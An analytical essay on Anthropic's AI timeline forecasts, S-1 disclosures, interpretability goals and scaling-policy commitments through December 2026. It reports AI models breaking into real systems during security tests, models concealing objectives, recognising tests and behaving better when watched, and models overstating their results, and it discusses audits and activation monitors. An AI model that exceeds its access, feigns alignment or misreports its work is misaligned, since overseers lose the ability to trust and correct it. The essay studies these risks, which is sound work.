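Greenblatt's main reason was a trend that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had measured in the length of software tasks AI can complete. If the trend held, AI at the end of 2026 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 16 hours, and 80% of the time on tasks that take three hours. Greenblatt thought that real work inside an AI company would be harder than METR's tasks. He also doubted that automating engineering would lead quickly to everything else. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress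 by only about 70%, and that powerful AI could arrive one to four years after engineering was fully automated.

He said in advance that if engineers were about three times faster by June 2026 and AI was usually completing multi-week tasks, he would raise the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%, and give it 25% by mid-2028 and 50% by the start of 2031. If 2026 instead went as he expected, he would move his own dates slightly later, and he thought Anthropic should then admit that it had been wrong.

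### Revenue projections and compute purchases

Dubach's *Two Anthropics* reports that Anthropic's investor presentations projected revenue of $26 billion for 2026 and $70 billion for 2028. It puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $78 billion through 2028. These sums are huge for a young company but small for one that owns a "country of geniuses". On Anthropic's forecast, that AI would already have been at work for at least several months by 2028, yet the revenue projected for that year is 0.14% of the world's annual wages, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimated at about $50 trillion.

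Patel raised the mismatch with Amodei in February 2026, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said that Anthropic's caution about buying computing power seemed rational for somebody with longer timelines, but he could not reconcile it with the forecast. He added that Amodei's outlook seemed compatible with the belief that trillions of dollars in revenue were ten years away.

Amodei answered that he was making separate forecasts for the technology and the revenue. He had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that the country of geniuses would arrive within one to two years, or maybe one to three, and he was at least 95% sure that it would arrive within ten. He was less certain how soon revenue would follow. Customers need time to adopt a technology, and a new drug still needs trials, factories and regulatory approval. Trillions of dollars in revenue might take another year or two, possibly five, though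 he doubted it would take that long. He found it hard to imagine that the industry would not reach trillions in revenue before 2030.

The delay matters because data centres take a year or two to build, so a company has to order them before it knows what it will earn. Anthropic began 2026 with revenue of about $10 billion a year, after several years of roughly tenfold growth. If that pace continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei imagined ordering $1 trillion of compute a year for five years to match that revenue. If revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, "no hedge on earth" could save him from bankruptcy.

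The table below extends his example to other purchases. It uses his illustrative assumptions from the same interview that half of a company's compute serves customers and that each dollar spent on that half can support up to three dollars of revenue. The other half trains new models. The table excludes all other costs, and the sizes of the two smaller purchases are invented.

| Compute bought for the year after 2027 | Growth stays tenfold (customers want $1 trillion of AI) | Growth is fivefold ($250 billion) | Revenue comes a year late ($100 billion) |
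|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | breaks even | loses $750 billion | loses $900 billion |
| $300 billion | gains $150 billion | loses $50 billion | loses $200 billion |
| $60 billion | gains $30 billion | gains $30 billion | gains $30 billion |

In the best case, a company that buys $60 billion of compute makes $120 billion less profit than one that buys $300 billion. But it survives in every case, while a company that buys $1 trillion is ruined if its revenue arrives a year late.

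If a company's leaders think there is a 50% chance that powerful AI will arrive on time and a 50% chance that revenue will then follow within the year, the chance of both is 25%, and buying for the early date would carry a 75% risk of bankruptcy. To bring that risk below 10%, they would have to be about 95% sure of each. Anthropic's modest purchases therefore show that its leaders were not almost certain of both, and Amodei had never claimed to be. The purchases are little help in judging whether he thought the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 was 50% or 5%, because he would have declined the trillion-dollar order either way.

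Patel objected that real geniuses would not have to wait for a bank or a drug company to hire them, because they could start their own companies or work on better AI. Amodei replied that the returns to extra compute diminish, and that a rival that spent $1 trillion a year where Anthropic spent $300 billion would gain something but might go bankrupt first. He added that the industry as a whole was building for the future he described. He said it was adding perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centres that year and roughly tripling that figure annually, which would bring its spending to multiple trillions of dollars a year by 2028 or 2029.

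Amodei's argument about bankruptcy is sound, but it depends on a delay before a "country of geniuses" earns enough to cover its costs. The longer that delay would be, the less accurate the phrase is. His warnings about danger don't have this problem, because a model that can help somebody attack a power grid is dangerous before any business has worked out how to use it.

Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors that it planned to be profitable from 2028, when a company that believed its own forecast would presumably put every dollar into a bigger datacenter. Amodei said that profit in this industry comes largely from forecasting errors, because a company that underestimates demand buys too little compute, sells most of it to customers and makes money, but has less compute left for research. He thought Anthropic could be profitable as early as 2026 if revenue grew fast enough.

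*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reported an operating profit of $1.62 billion for the first half of 2026, adjusted to exclude some large accounting items. Revenue for the same six months was $16.3 billion, about 14 times the figure for the first half of 2025. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Anthropic therefore took in about $33 billion in nine months, more than the investor presentations had projected for the whole year. The third-quarter rate comes to $67 billion a year, close to the projection for 2028.

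Anthropic's business grew much faster than those presentations projected, so anyone who had treated them as the company's real view of the future would have been misled. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic later admitted it had underestimated how much compute it would need.

### What Anthropic told investors in October 2026

Statements that Anthropic could be sued over might be stronger evidence of what it believes. On 26 October 2026, Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before first selling stock to the public. Under US securities law, buyers of the stock can sue if the document misstates or omits a material fact.

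A company can be sued for leaving a real danger out of an investor document, but an unnecessary warning carries little penalty, so lawyers include every risk they can think of. Anthropic's risk factors take up 93 of 335 pages, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). Those of SpaceX, which also develops AI, take up 38 of more than 250.

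Anthropic warned in the filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people within the company share the concern. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes more specific warnings. Claude writes a large and growing share of the company's code and increasingly does its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. Models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, so Anthropic may become less able to measure alignment. The whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

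Mills reported a disclosure that four Anthropic models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One of them used a password it had found to take administrator control. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks. This kind of disclosure is better evidence than the sentence about existential risk because it can be checked and a lawyer would not add it as a precaution.

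Mowshowitz read the same document and thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering matter, and understated Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Reporters who called the warnings extraordinary were comparing them with other companies' prospectuses, while Mowshowitz was comparing them with what Anthropic's leaders say elsewhere. The filing includes the possibility of catastrophe but not the chief executive's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly.

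A prospectus is a poor place to look for forecast dates, because US law gives listed companies some protection when an honest forecast fails but does not extend it to a first share offering. The business plan is more informative. Mowshowitz described its core as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and said that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. A company that thought self-improving AI was decades away would hardly build its plan around it. According to Ortutay, Anthropic also warned that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

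Anthropic's spending commitments had grown greatly since Patel's interview. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, counted at least $475 billion in commitments to buy cloud computing, and as much as $750 billion including chip leases. Tully added up seven contracts worth $630 billion and noted that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that amount, even if it never uses the computers. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion. Dubach had counted $78 billion through 2028, but these contracts may run longer, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

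Most of Anthropic's customers can reduce their use or leave at short notice. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments, but that it expects its growth rate to decline. This is a smaller version of the risk Amodei had described to Patel. Anthropic now had more money to fall back on, with about $122 billion in cash and short-term investments and perhaps another $100 billion expected from the offering.

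Anthropic could pay for even these purchases without powerful AI arriving soon. On an illustrative schedule of equal payments over five years, $750 billion would come to $150 billion a year, a little over twice the company's third-quarter revenue rate. A business selling useful but unremarkable AI could reach that much revenue if it kept growing for another year or two. The commitments are therefore consistent with a forecast of powerful AI in 2027 or one of powerful AI in 2035 with strong sales in the meantime.

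How Anthropic uses its compute is more informative than how much it buys. Kahn reported that in the first half of 2026 the company spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on running current models for customers. About 80% of that spending therefore went to future models, whereas Amodei had assumed half in his illustration for Patel. A company that privately expected slow progress would have less reason to spend so much of its compute budget on future models, although one that only feared falling behind its competitors might do the same.

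### Whether the warnings are marketing

Even if Anthropic's spending does not reveal a hidden belief in longer timelines, its public statements may be unreliable. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* argued along these lines in May 2026. It noted that Anthropic raised $30 billion at a $380 billion valuation seventeen days after Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, and it called the essay a pitch deck as well as a warning. Describing a technology as the most consequential in history warns the public but also attracts investors, and a company that presents itself as the responsible one gains an advantage over its competitors. The article also argued that Amodei's remedies, such as transparency laws and progressive taxes, were too mild for someone who really believed that civilisation might be destabilised within a year or two.

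Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested a different motive in November 2025. He accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that governments would regulate its open-source competitors out of existence.

By June 2026, critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing", or hyping its products "as so good that they're bad", according to Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026). Bloomberg raised the accusation after Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an account of how far Claude was speeding up the company's own work. Anthropic suggested at the same time that the world might benefit from a slowdown if other developers agreed to one and somebody could enforce it. Days earlier, the company had filed confidentially to go public.

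The coincidence of dates is weak evidence of motive, because Anthropic issues warnings and raises money so often that some of each will fall close together anyway. Anthropic was also issuing warnings before it had an established business. It published *Core Views* in 2023, the year its revenue went from zero to $100 million, according to The Decoder. But a start-up with no revenue has an even greater need for a story that attracts investors.

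The investor documents are a better test of whether the forecasts were a sales pitch. Anthropic made bolder claims to the public than to investors, which is close to the opposite of what we would expect if the forecasts were marketing. It told the public to expect a "country of geniuses" by early 2027, but showed investors a projection of $70 billion for 2028, which turned out to be far too low. By Mowshowitz's reading, it also said less about extinction in its prospectus than in its essays. Legal caution explains part of this pattern.

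Marketing explains Anthropic's claim that AI will soon match Nobel laureates better than it explains the company's warnings about risk. Investors like to hear that claim, so it deserves suspicion. It is harder to see why they would like to hear that AI may kill them, that nobody can insure against it and that governments may respond with sweeping regulation. Ortutay did observe that enormous risk combined with enormous potential is in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, since the company courts business customers by stressing how careful it is. Worrying about AI risk may well reassure a bank that wants a dependable supplier, but worrying about data leaks would too, without inviting Congress to restrict the product.

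The New Republic described the companies' situation as "structurally tragic" but stopped short of calling them hypocrites. It said that if one of them tried to stop, its employees would leave for competitors, its valuation would collapse and its investors would sue. On that account, the leaders may be sincere in what they say. Anthropic is somewhat better protected from investors than most companies because it is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose.

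A commercial motive would not make the warnings false. Greenblatt's agreement about the danger is useful because he disagreed with Anthropic about the date. He gave the early-2027 forecast only a 6% chance, but still thought powerful AI was more likely than not within ten years and that society was "massively underpreparing" for it.

### The forecast in December 2026

Late 2026 has almost passed without powerful AI, so the forecast now depends on the first half of 2027. One earlier prediction gives an idea of how far Amodei's dates tend to slip. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believed that November that this had not happened, though he called the situation complicated. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code by June 2026, and Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's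 code in September* (October 2026) reported that the share passed 90% in September. For Anthropic's own code, the prediction came true about a year late. A similar slip would move powerful AI to early 2028, and Amodei told Patel he would not be surprised to be wrong by a year or two.

Greenblatt's June milestone was a threefold speed-up of research engineers. Fortune reported that Anthropic's engineers were shipping roughly eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Infobae reported that by the third quarter each was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Both figures measure the volume of code rather than speed in Greenblatt's sense, and he had warned that volume is a poor guide to useful output. He pointed out that in autumn 2025, when Claude probably already wrote most of Anthropic's committed code, staff reported working only 20% to 40% faster. Still, gains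 this large make a threefold speed-up by the middle of 2026 plausible. If it happened, and if AI was also completing multi-week tasks, his rule would put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 15%.

He also thought the forecast implied that, by October or November, AI would usually complete massive software projects from scratch if the results were easy to check. Something close to this has happened in mathematics. In September, dozens of Claude agents working under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, as Anthropic described in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026).

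AI now also produces new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science that would make any human researcher's career. In October an internal Claude model found, with no human input, the core of an algorithm that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a central assumption of computer science, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Understanding AI (November 2026) called maths' most famous problem. He found it with Claude, guiding the approach until the model overtook him near the end. Amodei's 2024 definition of powerful AI included the ability to prove unsolved theorems.

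However, the definition requires such ability across most fields, and Greenblatt's version requires AI to run AI research almost alone. The evidence on this is mixed. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The odds therefore rose from about 1:99 to about 1:3, or roughly 35-fold in six months. Another 35-fold rise would bring the share to about 92% by February 2027, when AI research becomes almost fully automatic in Greenblatt's timeline. But two data points are a weak basis for a projection, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

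Epoch AI, a research group, tested the harder part of the job in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one to which they had not been exposed. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method. AI has advanced faster in mathematics than in AI research, possibly because a computer can check a proof, while finding out whether a research idea works takes judgement and expensive experiments.

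People at Anthropic have also given less confident dates. In May 2026, according to Axios, co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model would train its own successor from start to finish before 2029 at more than 60%. Greenblatt treated that ability as a minimum requirement for "powerful AI". If the chance is 60% and spread evenly from May 2026 through December 2028, about 26 percentage points fall before July 2027, and fewer if the chance rises with time. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote "We are not there yet" about recursive self-improvement and said it was not inevitable. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that some people doubted even this cautious account.

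Powerful AI by mid-2027 now looks considerably more likely than the 6% Greenblatt gave it, but still less likely than not. Progress this year has been faster than he expected but slower than the March 2027 timeline. He had written for Redwood Research that if that happened, he would move his own dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its dates later.

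## The goal of understanding models by 2027 and the state of alignment

In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic aimed to reach a point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He thought powerful AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, and he described a race between interpretability and powerful AI. With 2027 less than a month away, outsiders can compare the goal with what Anthropic's researchers now say their tools can do.

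### What interpretability is for

Interpretability is the study of what an AI model is doing internally. A language model turns the words it receives into long lists of numbers, called activations, and computes with them to produce words, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. Developers can see every number without knowing what the numbers mean, because nobody designs the structure that training produces.

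Researchers first examined a network's neurons, its individual computing units, one at a time. This mostly failed in language models because a typical neuron responded to many unrelated words and ideas. Amodei attributed this to superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept across several of them. Anthropic's researchers then used a technique called sparse autoencoders to find combinations of neurons that matched recognisable concepts, or "features". They found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion, so they had probably found at most 3% of Sonnet's features.

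They also began tracing "circuits", the steps by which some features activate others. When a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin". By April 2025 they had traced a small number of circuits by hand and expected a model to contain millions.

Amodei wanted this work to lead to a "brain scan" that would reveal lying, power-seeking and other faults. A deceptive model would behave well whenever it detected a possible test, so good behaviour is weak evidence that a model is honest. A scan could provide independent evidence, but only if developers did not train the model to pass it. Amodei also advised them not to use the results to guide training too often, since each use would leak a little information about the test into the model. In an early trial, one team planted a flaw in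 a model and several other teams found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

He said he would "bet strongly" that a reliable scan for even very advanced AI would exist within five to ten years, or between April 2030 and April 2035. The goal for 2027 was more modest, because it covered only most problems and did not mention very advanced AI. If powerful AI arrived at the end of 2027, the reliable scan would come more than two years too late, even at the early end of his range.

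Amodei hoped to gain time through export controls on computer chips. He thought the controls could give democracies a one- or two-year lead over China, and that democracies could use part of it to improve interpretability before going further. Even a two-year delay would only postpone powerful AI from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029. His plan could therefore work only if powerful AI came later than its earliest date or interpretability came sooner than he was betting, and he admitted there might not be enough time.

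### Steering the bus

Amodei opened the essay by calling the progress of AI "inexorable". He wrote that "we can't stop the bus, but we can steer it", meaning that people can change the order in which developers build things and how they release them.

Critics replied that he described the race as though he could only watch it, even though Anthropic decides how quickly to improve Claude and how to divide its money and researchers between capabilities and interpretability. Some readers also objected that he had asserted that progress is inevitable without arguing for it, and that this was a very convenient belief for somebody who runs an AI company.

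Anthropic has a great deal of control over whether its understanding of Claude keeps up with Claude's abilities. If it delayed a model by a year, its researchers would have another year to learn how to examine that model. It has much less control over whether the field of interpretability keeps up with the whole industry, and a year's delay at Anthropic would do little good if a less careful rival built powerful AI in the meantime. The bus is a fair image for the industry, but it doesn't suit a single company, which can slow down without stopping anyone else.

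Amodei also weakened one of Anthropic's original reasons for building frontier models, which was that safety research requires them. When he urged academics to work on interpretability, he wrote that they could study many parts of it without huge computational resources. He can still argue that building frontier models gives Anthropic influence. That is a reason to keep building them, but it doesn't settle how fast the company should do so.

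He urged competitors to invest in interpretability too, warning that Anthropic would otherwise use it to win customers in industries that need explanations for decisions. This could spread the research quickly, but the critics worried that if understanding a model also makes it more useful, success in interpretability would speed up the development of more capable models as well as the effort to understand them.

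### Hubinger's easy and hard problems

A missed deadline matters more if alignment turns out to be hard. In November 2025, Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who puts the odds of human extinction at over 10%, explained why he was worried in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025), which he adapted from a document he had written for colleagues. He considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" and expected Anthropic to cope with any fault that people can easily detect. But he worried that researchers had so far met only the easy versions of the problems.

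One of these problems is how to oversee models once they do things too complex for people to understand. People can find and correct a model's faults when they can read a record of what it did and judge it. Hubinger thought that in late 2025 people could still follow what models were doing, even if the records were sometimes long.

The other is generalisation: whether a model that behaves well where people can check will also behave well where they can't. In a talk in early 2024, Hubinger had named three ways this could go wrong, and he now reviewed them.

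| What might produce a misaligned model | Chance of a catastrophic problem, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text | 5–10% | 1–5%, because much larger models have not shown the problem |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a bad "persona" | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Hardly encountered yet, and still the most worrying |

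A persona is a character that a model has learnt to imitate from human writing. Training rewards whichever persona performs best. Hubinger thinks training has mostly brought out crude characters from fiction about AI, the kind that resort to blackmail in tests, because a weak model imitates a scheming superintelligence badly. A stronger model could play the superintelligence well, and that character would be much better at hiding its misalignment.

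Developers have a commercial reason to train AI on long tasks such as running a company, where gaining money and influence brings success. Enough of this training may create an agent with long-term goals of its own. Such an agent would have a reason to appear aligned, because developers would otherwise change its goals. If it did appear aligned, further training would not correct those goals, because developers would see no bad behavior to train against.

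If the three dangers were independent, Hubinger's 2024 figures would imply a 32% to 43% chance that at least one proved catastrophic. With his new, lower figure for pretraining, the chance would be 29% to 39%. Two years of good news about pretraining lowered the total by only about three percentage points because he had never thought it was the main danger. He gave no new figures for the other two.

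Other researchers found the same years more reassuring. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reported that Adrià Garriga-Alonso had quit his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that models absorb an understanding of human values from text, and that because models improve gradually, developers can fail many times and learn from it. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the British research agency ARIA, cut his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50% to 5–8%.

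Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Greenblatt, who doubts Anthropic's forecast, agreed that much would break down once models were superhuman. The optimists' evidence comes from models that people can still check, so it is good evidence about the next generation but weaker evidence about a country of geniuses.

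### Catching misalignment without solving it

Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, did not expect researchers to gain a deep understanding of alignment in time. In *Putting up Bumpers*, an Anthropic essay giving his own opinions, he proposed a plan that doesn't require one.

Developers would train a model with existing methods and then audit it using a combination of interpretability, attempts to provoke bad behaviour and other tests. If they found signs of misalignment, they would look for the rough cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They would release the model only once the warning signs had gone, and would keep monitoring it after release. Bowman did not think any one method would be reliable enough, but he expected half a dozen good ones together to catch any dangerous fault in an early human-level system.

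That depends on the methods failing for different reasons. If six tests each miss half of all misaligned models, and their failures are independent, a misaligned model has less than a 2% chance of passing all six. If the same trick defeats every test, so that they all miss the same models, the chance is 50%.

Retraining until a model passes the tests creates another difficulty. Suppose the tests pass every aligned model and 10% of misaligned ones. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, the first model to pass has about a 9% chance of being misaligned. If 95% of attempts do, the chance is about 66%. Developers would need an average of about two attempts in the first case and seven in the second, so a long run of failures should make them distrust the model that finally passes. Bowman acknowledged this problem and added that repeated attempts also favour models that happen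 to evade the tests. Amodei's advice to use the brain scan sparingly addresses the same danger.

Bowman expected his assumptions to start failing once AI was substantially better than people at reasoning. Powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, is near or past that limit. The hope is that human-level models will do much of the safety research needed for their successors. Hubinger also supports this plan, but warned that these models must be aligned and that a company in a race may not have time to wait for their results.

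Anthropic's official safety case also combines several imperfect arguments. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe and pervasive misalignment it did not know about. It gave four reasons, each of which makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the misalignment existed anyway, Anthropic thought its other safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It also acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could undermine several of the four reasons at once.

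### The change of priorities in December 2026

On 3 December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey wrote that the team's main focus had been a long-term effort to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into components and describing how these interact, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Over the previous year the team had moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise.

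Some of the reasons for the change suggest that Hubinger's easy period is ending. He had written that misaligned models were easy to catch partly because they stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI had found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

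Claude models also broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the break-ins to poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The most promising of the new tools translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more information the description must contain. A close match does not guarantee that the description is true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. Anthropic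 used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

Researchers can also alter the activity they find inside a model. *Balancing rigor and utility* describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had scored 0% for misalignment in a test. When researchers suppressed the activity associated with recognising a test, the score rose to 8%. A developer who looked only at the model's behaviour would have thought it safer than it was.

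Some tools of this kind are already in everyday use. *AI safety at the frontier* reports that by January 2026 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both built detectors that read activations to catch people misusing their models, although these did not look for misalignment in the models themselves. By December Anthropic was using the translation tools as the basis for monitors on its working systems. Lindsey reported that such monitoring catches some things that reading a model's output misses, but is not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

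One auditing experiment suggests how far Anthropic still is from understanding its models. Anthropic asked an AI auditor to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, without seeing the data used to train it. The auditor succeeded in fewer than 3% of trials without the translation tool and in 12% to 15% with it. This was a hard test on one planted fault, so the figures do not measure the share of all problems that Anthropic can find. At the 12% to 15% rate, at least one of five or six independent attempts would more likely than not succeed, but someone would still have to identify the correct answer.

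Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind lowered its ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) described a shift there a year earlier, from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to practical problems.

Nick Cammarata of the AI start-up Goodfire thinks the field gave up too soon. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition, and that most neurons are understandable even in models with trillions of parameters. For instance, it argues that a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both. MIT Technology Review quoted sceptics, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). Chris Potts of Stanford University called the argument little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.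 If Cammarata is right, Anthropic moved away from trying to understand models fully just as this was becoming possible.

### Whether Anthropic met its goal

"By 2027" most naturally means by the start of that year. Anthropic will almost certainly miss that deadline, because a tool that can "reliably detect most model problems" would be good enough to serve as a primary line of defence. If the phrase instead means by the end of 2027, some of the work could still pay off in time, since Lindsey's window of 6 to 18 months runs from June 2027 to June 2028.

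Anthropic has still partly met the goal. Its tools find faults that other methods miss, and it uses them before and after releasing models, which it could hardly do in April 2025. The change of priorities may make the 2027 goal easier to reach, because detecting faults may not require a full understanding of the model, just as a doctor can detect many diseases without a complete theory of the body. But the team is no longer mainly pursuing the fuller understanding that Amodei wanted to have before AI became overwhelmingly powerful.

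The goal was also too vague to assess precisely, since Amodei did not define "reliably" or "most". Anthropic has set clearer goals elsewhere. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records one for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. By 1 January 2027, an internal system had to match the combined results of everyone in the company's public bug-hunting programme. Anthropic reported success in October 2026.

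### What a missed goal implies for pace

Bowman's plan never relied on deep understanding of models, which is a reason not to slow down over a missed interpretability goal. But it does rely on the tests as a group staying ahead of the models. If models' written reasoning becomes less informative, interpretability has to improve enough to make up the loss, and further if models are also getting better at recognising tests. Bowman wrote that if alignment proves slow and expensive, success requires conditions in which developers can take as much time as they need.

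Amodei's own reasoning supports delay more directly. In 2025 he called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how powerful AI works. He did not treat understanding as all or nothing, so partial progress counts, and missing the goal does not oblige Anthropic to stop. But he proposed using part of a lead to delay so that interpretability could catch up. If interpretability is late but powerful AI arrives on time, the case for doing so is stronger than it was when he wrote.

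Anthropic's rule in its 2023 strategy was to allow for the pessimistic scenario until there is sufficient evidence against it. Good behaviour alone cannot provide that evidence. Interpretability was supposed to help distinguish safe models from deceptive ones, and until it can do so reliably, Anthropic must keep allowing for the pessimistic scenario under its own rule.

In a footnote, Amodei doubted that even companies in democratic countries could agree to slow down, though he thought it "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged. He expected that evidence to come most probably from interpretability. This makes a slowdown hard to achieve, because if interpretability is late, a slowdown is needed more but there is less evidence to persuade anyone to accept one. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence of harm, but Anthropic traced them to the pursuit of narrow tasks,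 while Amodei was looking for signs of a general intent to deceive people and gain power. A company that waits for signs of such intent may have to build a dangerous system before it can find them.

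## The promise to pause training and its removal in 2026

In its 2023 strategy, Anthropic advised developers to allow for the worst case but did not say at what point it would itself stop. That September, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), it promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It withdrew the promise in February 2026.

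The idea came from METR, the organisation whose measurements Greenblatt used. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asked each developer to state what level of AI capability it could handle safely with its current protections, and under what conditions it would be too dangerous to continue. METR offered these voluntary commitments as a first step and thought they would not be enough to contain the risks.

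### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely copying the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. Claude 2, its model at the time, was at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to add much risk. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

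Before training a model at each level, Anthropic had to improve its security, because somebody might steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also had to add protections against misuse before letting anyone use the model. If it became able to build models before it could meet these requirements, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models".

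To avoid crossing a threshold by accident, Anthropic planned to test models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better methods. It aimed for the tests to trigger at one-sixth of the dangerous level. If danger began at 60 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 10. A model that narrowly passed at 9.9 units would be tested again at 39.6, before reaching 60.

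If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. It could continue if the test turned out too cautious. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model was already past it, the company would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

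The promise to pause was Anthropic's first detailed answer to the charge of inconsistency. A company that fears catastrophe does not have to slow down today if it has named the evidence that would make it stop. People who disagreed about the odds of disaster could still agree on the tests. When Anthropic announced the policy, it said a pause would push it to solve safety problems, because it could not resume scaling until it did. Its statement *Responsible Capability Scaling*, which welcomed the British government's support for such policies, called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of rules the company was "unilaterally adopting".

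Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the first version that another company's catastrophically risky model would not make it acceptable for Anthropic to have one too. The only exception was an emergency in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only after consulting governments.

### The policy before version 3

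By May 2025 Anthropic had reorganised the policy around "capability thresholds", each with its "required safeguards". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had four main thresholds:

| What the model can do | What Anthropic had to have in place |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | ASL-3 security and protections against misuse |
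| Substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme | ASL-4 protections, not yet defined |
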